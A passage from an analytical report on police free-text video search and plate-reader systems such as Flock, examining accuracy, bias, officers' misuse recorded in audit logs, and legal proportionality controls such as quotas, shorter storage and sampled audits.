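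Limits on time and place make a much bigger difference than ranking. If the officer searches only the 64 hours of footage that one person could review in a day, she covers about 1,800 appearances and gets about two wrong results. If five of the robber's ten appearances fall within those hours, the software finds four or five of them, and about 70 per cent of the results are correct. If x is one in 100,000, the robber ranks first 98 per cent of the time. Narrowing the search this way only works when police know roughly where and when to look.

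Ranking can't help with live alerts, because the software must flag or ignore each passer-by as she appears. TechRadar describes a Flock tool that monitors part of a city until someone appears who fits a description such as "person wearing scrubs". At the example's rates, an alert covering every camera would produce more than 300 false alarms a day.

Human review removes most wrong results in an amount of time that police can manage. At five seconds a picture, an officer could check all 10,009 results in about 14 hours, whereas watching the footage itself would take 212 years. Even a search with a precision of 0.09 per cent is therefore useful and would easily pass the suitability question, but the officer would have to look at thousands of pictures of strangers.

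If a search returns nine right results and about 10,000 wrong ones, a reviewer who keeps all nine and dismisses 99 per cent of the wrong ones still has about 100 wrong leads. More than 90 per cent of the people she might follow up are then innocent, and they are the strangers who look most like the suspect. The problem grows with the archive, because a larger one is more likely to contain a close lookalike.

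A case in San Diego shows how review can fail. In November 2025 police there chased a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but couldn't read its number plate. According to Times of San Diego, a plate reader five miles away photographed another red Alfa Romeo 23 seconds after officers first tried to stop the suspect. A detective decided it was the same car because of its red paint and tinted windows. Police arrested Hugo Parra, a passenger, and brought the victim to see him. The victim said he recognised the jacket, beard and skin colour. Parra spent nearly a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

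Nobody seems to have typed a description into a search box in this case, but the same error could easily follow a typed search. The detective and the victim both confirmed the match by the same features that had made the car and the man look right, so their agreement added little. The time and place of the photograph were independent evidence against the match. To catch such errors, a reviewer has to check something that the software did not use.

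### Products in use

No one seems to have published an independent test of a free-text search product on a city's footage. The evidence on deployed systems comes from related tasks, and much of it is unfavourable.

Axis' *Free-text search* (2026), a technical paper for customers, describes the software's limits more openly than most sales material does. Like Verkada, Axis warns that searches for actions can be difficult, and it says the same of searches that involve counting or emotions. The software keeps one picture for each moving object, so a search for a badge on somebody's chest will presumably fail if that picture shows her back. Axis gives no accuracy figures. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* page quotes a user who used to look through 6,000 hits and now gets three cars. The reader can tell from this how much the software leaves out, but not whether the right car was among the three.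 Flock's software warns officers that AI can make mistakes but, as TechRadar notes, gives them no real way to judge how often.

ACLU of Minnesota's *Communities should reject surveillance products* reports that IPVM, an independent publication that tests security equipment, has tested all of Flock's major competitors, but Flock has refused to let it examine one of its plate readers. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions* reports that IPVM also tested face recognition in products from eight companies, including Verkada and BriefCam, and that the results often fell short of claims of 99 per cent accuracy.

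Police in Roseville, California, checked 1,427 plate camera alerts for vehicles flagged as stolen or used in a serious crime and found that 71 per cent were wrong, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). Searches for clothing may be even less accurate, because clothes, unlike number plates, are not designed to be legible and unique.

In *I tried Wyze Cam's new AI-Fueled Video Search feature*, a Tom's Guide journalist tested free-text search on a home camera. Searching for "white dog" found the dog but missed some clips of it, while "blue shirt" and "stroller" found nothing. A cheap home camera is a weak stand-in for a police system, but the test shows that a search can miss relevant footage.

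The French Olympics experiment gives the best data on difficult footage, although its software looked for preset events. According to the evaluation committee's report on the government site Vie publique, rain forced operators to switch off some cameras temporarily, and the software worked much worse at night. It did better in metro corridors than in open spaces. Operators often mount cameras high up to protect them from damage, which makes people smaller in the picture and harder to analyse.

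At the Cannes film festival the software raised 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer on the spot. The town got better results in later trials, after spending more time adjusting the system. During the Olympics the Paris transport operator, RATP, received 1,222 correct alerts and 324 false ones about people entering forbidden areas, a precision of 79 per cent. Only 11 of those alerts were of any practical use. A court deciding whether a measure works needs to know how many alerts were useful at least as much as it needs to know the precision.

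The French Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the technology permanent or giving it up. That conclusion is fair, and it leaves a judge with little evidence on the question of suitability.

### Who bears the errors

The errors fall mostly on people who resemble the description used in the search. If a witness describes a young Black man in a grey hoodie, most of the wrong results will show young Black men in grey hoodies, even if the software treats everyone alike. Flock blocks some search terms about race, ethnicity and religion, but 404 Media found that officers' searches still sometimes mentioned the target's race.

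Software can add its own bias at several points. A program has to detect a person before anyone can search for her. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports that a common detection program found 55 per cent of lighter-skinned people in a standard picture collection and 49 per cent of darker-skinned people. CLIP, the model that Verkada's search builds on, also matched captions to pictures of men better than to pictures of women. Someone the software misses is less likely to be arrested by mistake, but police are also less likely to find her if she goes missing.

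Newer research on video has also found bias. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, showed a model videos that differed only in the performer's skin tone. The model labelled a light-skinned person as "cartwheeling" and a dark-skinned person making the same movement as performing capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art. An officer's search for "fighting" could return or miss a person depending on their skin tone.

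Vague queries carry the most risk because the model has to guess what the words mean. In *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about the character of people in pictures. For over 80 per cent of the negative traits, they leaned towards yes more than average when the person had darker skin. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) warns that a model which associates Middle Eastern people with terrorism could lead to biased surveillance. A search for "suspicious person" would invite this kind of guess much more than a search for a green coat.

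Clothing and posture can also cause errors. The French software sometimes overlooked travellers whose clothes were close in colour to the floor or wall, and then reported their luggage as abandoned. It also mistook people who were sitting still, particularly homeless people, for abandoned objects. None of these studies measured bias in free-text person search, so the size of that bias is unknown.

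### What accuracy does to the balance

A wrong result harms an innocent person, whether through a glance at her picture or a month in jail. For this reason, the German constitutional court counts error among the factors that make an analysis a severe intrusion. Errors also take police time away from the right lead. When police look for the robber or the missing girl in the green coat, more accurate software therefore both reduces the harm to innocent people and makes the search more useful.

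The effect is different when police follow one person across the city. Software that loses him at every second corner produces a patchy record. More accurate software produces a full account of his month, and that completeness makes the record both more useful to the police and more intrusive. In Alexy's formula, these two effects can cancel out. The search for the robber was a tie because the intrusion was moderate (2), the aim was serious (4) and the search would only plausibly help (½). If a patchy record starts from the same grades, reliable software raises the ½ to 1 and the intrusion to serious (4), which gives W = 4 / (4 × 1) = 1, still a tie.

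Greater accuracy only makes the placard search worse, because its correct results are what does the harm.

Norfolk successfully argued that its cameras were too sparse to track anyone. A police force that made a similar argument about poor search software could not rely on it for long, because a vendor can replace the model behind a text box without changing anything the officer sees. Poor software also protects people unreliably, because the errors that make a suspect harder to track harm the strangers it confuses with him.

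Limiting the cameras and hours searched avoids much of this conflict, because it reduces both the number of wrong results and how much of a person's movements a correct search can reveal.

Police could also measure accuracy on their own cameras instead of relying on vendors. They could ask twenty volunteers to walk known routes, have a colleague describe each volunteer from memory, and count how many of the volunteers' appearances the search finds and how many strangers it also returns. They would have to repeat the test at night, in the rain and after each update.

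## Whether case-by-case checks work when a search takes seconds

After a police force has thoroughly tested the software on its own cameras, someone still has to decide whether each search is justified. Usually an officer, but sometimes a judge, applies the proportionality test to one search at a time. This method dates from a time when a search took hours or days of work.

### What changes when searches are cheap

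Watching tape used to take so long that officers ruled out most trivial searches before anyone considered privacy. A typed search takes an officer seconds, so only the legal check is left to prevent trivial searches, and it now takes far longer than the search. If she spends ten minutes considering the four questions and writing down her answers, 12 searches take two hours of her shift, and she will be tempted to copy her last answer.

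Checking searches one at a time also hides their combined effect. A query over the whole archive compares the typed words with all 10 million pictures, although officers look at only a few of them. Suppose police in the example city run 100 searches a day and look at the first 50 results each time. In 30 days they look at 150,000 pictures, or 1.5 per cent of the archive. The commuter in the red jacket appears in 240 pictures. If every picture were equally likely to come up, the chance that an officer saw her at least once would be 1 − 0.985²⁴⁰, or about 97 per cent. A red jacket would come up more often than a grey coat, but police would probably still see most regular commuters within a month. An officer who assesses a single search sees only 50 pictures of strangers and can honestly call the intrusion slight.

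Typed searches are easier to check than tape viewing. Software can record every query with the officer's account, the time and a stated reason, whereas an officer who watched a tape left no record of whom she had looked at. These query logs are the best evidence of how officers behave when searching takes little effort. Most of the logs that journalists and campaigners have obtained come from Flock's American camera network.

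### Searches for people

The news site 404 Media reviewed log data and found that police departments had used FreeForm, Flock's free-text search, at least hundreds of times to look for people instead of cars. Officers searched by build, clothing and tattoos, and sometimes by race or signs of political affiliation. Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* also cites searches for a "male with tattoos" and for a white, blonde woman whom the officer described down to the colours of her shoes. The woman's description resembles one a witness might give and would fit few people, whereas "male with tattoos" would fit a large share of the men in any American town.

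Some of the published examples came from Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects Flock's logs from public authorities. The site describes its data as incomplete and often redacted, so "hundreds" is a minimum and an unknown share of all searches. The logs also don't record whether the results were right or what officers did with them.

They also do not show where a description came from, so a reader cannot tell whether a search that mentioned signs of political views was meant to find one suspect or everyone who held those views.

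### Reasons officers give

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) examined a different part of the log, the box where officers give their reason for looking up a vehicle. It searched entries from June 2024 to October 2025 for "roma" and similar terms, including an ethnic slur. More than 80 agencies had used such terms in hundreds of searches, many of which mentioned no suspected crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, ran six of the searches with a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. EFF generally left out "Romanian" and ambiguous uses of "traveler", and it excluded one agency that said the word it had entered was somebody's name.

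The count does not show that the drivers were Romani, or that police picked them out for that reason. Palos Heights, Illinois, said that its two dozen searches all belonged to one investigation of suspected contracting fraud. Fairfax County, Virginia, which ran more than 150, defended the wording by saying it came from labels that other agencies had already attached to the cases. EFF gives no total number of searches for comparison, and it is not neutral, since it wants cities to end their contracts with Flock. But its most damaging finding still stands, which is that the searches ran through the systems of thousands of departments and none of them appears to have objected.

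Other entries have nothing to do with crime. In a later review, EFF found that police in Little Elm, Texas, had run ten searches across 6,306 networks with the reason "EMPLOYMENT", apparently to check job applicants. Delaware's state police ran nine searches in March 2025 in connection with protests by an animal-rights group, according to EFF. Tsui (2026) reports in *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock And Putting 'LMAO,' 'WEIRD KID,'* that officers also entered "Sexy", which suggests they expected nobody to read the reasons they gave.

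Officers who write such entries are at least being candid. Senator Ron Wyden, in a letter that Techdirt quotes, pointed out that an officer with something to hide can type "investigation". 404 Media has also reported on documents instructing police to be "as vague as permissible" about why they use Flock.

The Washington Post found at least 50 officers who had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers, often to follow girlfriends and ex-wives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). The Post later confirmed more than a dozen further cases. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* analyses one set of records in which a single user looked up the same plate 411 times in less than a year. These cases don't show how common misuse is, because they include only officers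 who got caught, but they do show that a log can hold obvious evidence for months without anyone acting on it.

### Flock's changes of August 2026

A week after the Post's report, the company announced new controls, and it added one more in a letter to a senator in September:

| | Before | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of plate data | 30 days by default | 7 days by default for new customers, optional for existing ones |
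| Stated reason | Free text | Menu of offence types |
| Case number | Optional since July 2025 | Compulsory by the end of 2026, except in emergencies |
| Audit Assistance, software that flags unusual searching | Optional since April 2026 | Compulsory by the end of 2026 |
| Officers whose searching looks abnormal | No automatic action | Locked out until an administrator reviews the searches |
| Searches by outside agencies | Allowed or refused agency by agency | Each city can also limit them to certain offences |

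Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told The Washington Post that the logs had worked because they exposed the officers who abused the system. His claim has some support. Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* that Savannah's police department dismissed six employees in August over improper searches it had discovered through Flock's audit function. But about two thirds of Flock's 7,000 police customers had not turned the function on, and much of what the public knows about the abuse came from outsiders who requested the logs.

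Critics objected mainly to who does the checking. Administrators inside each agency review the flagged searches, and in some towns the administrator is the police chief. Several chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over misuse. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents the drivers who sued Norfolk, says audits there could not work because the auditors were understaffed. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason before searching* (2026) reports that Flock keeps no single count of confirmed misuse and leaves customers to judge whether a search was justified.

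Flock does not disclose what Audit Assistance counts as abnormal, beyond examples such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searching in the middle of the night. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, advised "a healthy dose of skepticism" until someone shows that it works. The tool seems well suited to catching stalkers, but less suited to catching a disproportionate search that is otherwise ordinary. Police Magazine names Fairfax County's police as early testers. That force considered its wording about Romani people proper, so it would have had no reason to act on a warning about it.

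The menu of reasons stops officers from entering a slur or "LMAO", but it also means outsiders can no longer find such entries, and a stalker can still pick "stolen vehicle". The case number partly makes up for this, because an auditor can compare it with the case file. But it proves only that a case exists. A detective investigating a genuine assault could enter that case's number and search for everybody who carried a placard.

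Outside checking has also become harder. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that Flock has severely limited the information in its logs. According to Have I Been Flocked?, the company even removed the coded user numbers that let readers spot odd behavior by one account without learning whose it was. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published log can expose the people police searched for. An independent auditor with full access could check the searches without making those people's information public.

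EFF's *Too Little Too Late Flock Admits Their Technology Needs Reforms* (2026) observes that nothing stops Flock from reversing the changes if customers leave for a rival. EFF and the Institute for Justice both want searches of stored plate data to require a warrant, which would keep case-by-case checks but give them to a judge. The time needed to apply for a warrant would itself discourage trivial searches, much as having to watch tape once did. It would also delay urgent searches unless the law made an exception.

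Flock has meanwhile made broad searches easier. In August, *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) described a WIRED investigation of a Flock product that lets police find people by their movements, without starting from a plate, a name or a crime. Reviewers checking which case a search belongs to have little to examine if police use the search to find a suspect in the first place.

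### Britain's 25,000 face searches a month

British police run 25,000 or more facial recognition searches a month, about 300,000 a year, on the Police National Database, which holds photographs of people they have arrested before. Some forces also search their own systems. Hesse's police, by comparison, use their data platform about 15,000 times a year.

Independent reviewers could still look at every one of the British searches. At ten minutes each, 300,000 searches would take 50,000 hours, or about 29 people working full time for a year. Typed video search could easily require more reviewers. If 1,000 detectives in one large force each ran ten searches a day, reviewing each day's searches would take more than 1,600 hours, or over 200 full-time staff.

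No published inspection seems to have checked how many of the 25,000 monthly searches were necessary or proportionate. The Home Office cites tests by the National Physical Laboratory, but these measured the software's accuracy and bias, not officers' reasons for using it. The department also credits such searches with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024, but it doesn't give a total number of arrests to compare with the total number of searches, so nobody can say how often a search helps.

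Police face a stricter procedure to search passport or immigration photographs. Home Office staff run the search, and only after satisfying themselves that less intrusive methods have failed and that the intrusion is proportionate. They accept requests only for serious crime, national security and the protection of life. The check is still case-by-case, but it is made by someone who isn't trying to solve the case. The consultation asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve such searches in future, and who should review the records.

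### Assessing the tool instead of the query

Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, propose a framework for judging how intrusive automated analysis is. They wrote it for CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, after interviews and focus groups with 14 people, mostly government and police lawyers and practitioners. It groups nearly 50 questions under six headings:

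- Datasets: how sensitive they are, how many uninvolved people they contain, and whether a smaller amount would do.
- Results: how accurate they are, who receives them, and how the intrusion grows from one person to a whole population.
- Human inspection: when a person looks at the results, and whether there are too many to review.
- Tool design: what biases it has, and how far the user can change its cut-off scores.
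- Data management: who has access, and when the data is deleted.
- Timelines and resources: how urgent and grave the threat is.

Several of the framework's questions suit video search well. Asking whether a tool brings "a step change in the scale of results" would distinguish a search index from an officer watching a tape, and asking about cut-off scores would reveal how many strangers each search shows. But nobody will answer 50 questions before a search that takes seconds. The framework makes more sense for a force deciding whether to buy the software or a regulator deciding which kinds of search to allow.

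Janjeva and colleagues present the questions as prompts rather than a formula for reaching a verdict. Interviewees with a legal background tended to raise the most doubts about numerical scores, and a police representative feared "false confidence" in the middle ground, where the details matter most. The approach leaves room for discretion, but two forces could answer every question the same way and still reach opposite conclusions.

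The report also criticises agencies for assessing one activity at a time. It recommends that organisations count the automated systems they run, measure how fast their data processing grows, and map which systems feed into others. Its interviewees rarely or never raised how intrusion scales up across a population, which suggests that practitioners who judge single cases do not naturally think about the total. One interviewee defended this, arguing that bystanders' small losses cannot be added up to outweigh a threatened life. That is a good reason to allow an urgent search, but it doesn't justify the thousands of searches in which no life is at risk.

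An outside body could approve a whole programme instead, much as the Strasbourg court wanted outside approval for categories of search terms in bulk interception. It might allow searches for vehicles and clothing for a year, limit their scope, and review the results before renewing the approval. The body could then check whether the last thousand searches had solved anything, which it could not learn by assessing a single search. Janjeva and colleagues similarly argue that each increase in surveillance eventually reduces harm by less than the one before.

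Programme approval could also become routine if the reviewer relied on the force's own figures and renewed everything. One police lawyer told the researchers that the lawyer's organisation had stopped projects that no longer seemed likely to achieve their aim. This is mild evidence that repeated review can end projects, but it comes from an insider who named no examples. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the CETaS framework, although the CETaS report recommended one.

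### Quotas and shorter storage

A quota on the hours of footage police search would bring back some of the scarcity that slow searching used to impose. A limit on the number of queries would work badly, because officers could make each one broader. Ten officers watching recordings full-time at eight times normal speed, for 1,700 hours a year each, could get through 10 × 1,700 × 8 = 136,000 hours of footage a year. A quota of that size would allow 2,125 searches of 64 hours each, but not even one search of the whole 360,000-hour archive. Police would have to choose which crimes deserved wide searches, and splitting a large search into small ones would not reduce the hours counted against the quota.

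Any yearly limit on searches would be somewhat arbitrary, and a force that had used up its quota by October would need an exception to look for a missing child. No police force appears to have tried such a limit. German lawyers have discussed a related idea, an "overall surveillance account", in which legislators would add up existing surveillance before approving more.

Storing footage for less time is simpler and is already done. It limits how far back any search can trace a person. With seven days of footage instead of 30, a search for the commuter could return about 60 sightings of her instead of 240. It does less to reduce the number of strangers officers see, because an officer who looks at the first 50 results will still look at 50 from the smaller archive.

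Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, says that over 90 per cent of searches without a full plate take place within a week, presumably of the incident. If so, keeping everyone's data for 30 days rather than seven helps with fewer than one in ten of these searches, which weakens the claim that police need the full 30 days. But the later searches may include slow investigations of serious crimes, and the figure omits full-plate searches, which officers use to trace a known car's past movements. For slow cases, Flock offers Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve particular data for an active investigation. The ACLU, in *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), doubts that feature and wants storage cut to 48 hours.

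### Sampling the logs and limiting the software

An auditor can check a random sample of searches instead of reading every query. If one search in a hundred is improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one improper search (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). That holds whether the force ran 3,000 searches that month or 25,000, and reviewing the sample takes 50 hours at ten minutes per search. Random sampling is poor at finding rare abuse. If only one search in a thousand is improper, the same sample has about a 26 per cent chance of including one. Software that looks for patterns is better at finding rare abuse because it can flag 411 searches for one plate. A force needs both methods, because the software is unlikely to pick out a single placard search.

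The auditor must also see the case file. The ACLU of Oregon argues that logs are an inadequate check when they depend on what officers report about themselves, and the reason box supports that argument because officers fill it in themselves. With the file, an auditor could ask whether a witness mentioned a red jacket and whether police needed to search 500 cameras for it.

Technical limits stop a search before it happens. In California, Flock Safety has blocked searches containing certain words related to immigration or reproductive healthcare since July 2025, and it has required an offence type since December 2025. Wyden's objection applies here because an officer can leave the words out, so a fall in blocked searches would be weak evidence that officers had stopped searching for these purposes. Officers can't get around limits on cameras, hours and the number of results by rewording a search.

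### Evidence from the FBI

The best evidence that controls can reduce searching comes from an archive of messages collected under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The law lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the FBI can search part of that collection for Americans. FBI staff improperly searched it for protesters and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

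In 2021 the FBI stopped including this data in searches by default, so staff had to choose to include it. It also began requiring staff to give a written reason before reading the results of a search for an American, and to get a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more queries. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year ending November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 57,000 the year after.

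The fall overstates the effect, because more than half of the 3 million searches came from a single hacking investigation. The figures also don't show whether the remaining searches were justified, or whether staff gave up some useful ones. But the drop from 119,000 to 57,000 came after that investigation was no longer in the count, which suggests that modest obstacles can change habits.

A city could easily make the same change of default. Its search tool could cover only vehicles on one camera until the officer chose to add people or other cameras. The city could also require a second person to approve any search covering more than a set number of hours. The log would then record each choice to widen a search, and an auditor could start with those.
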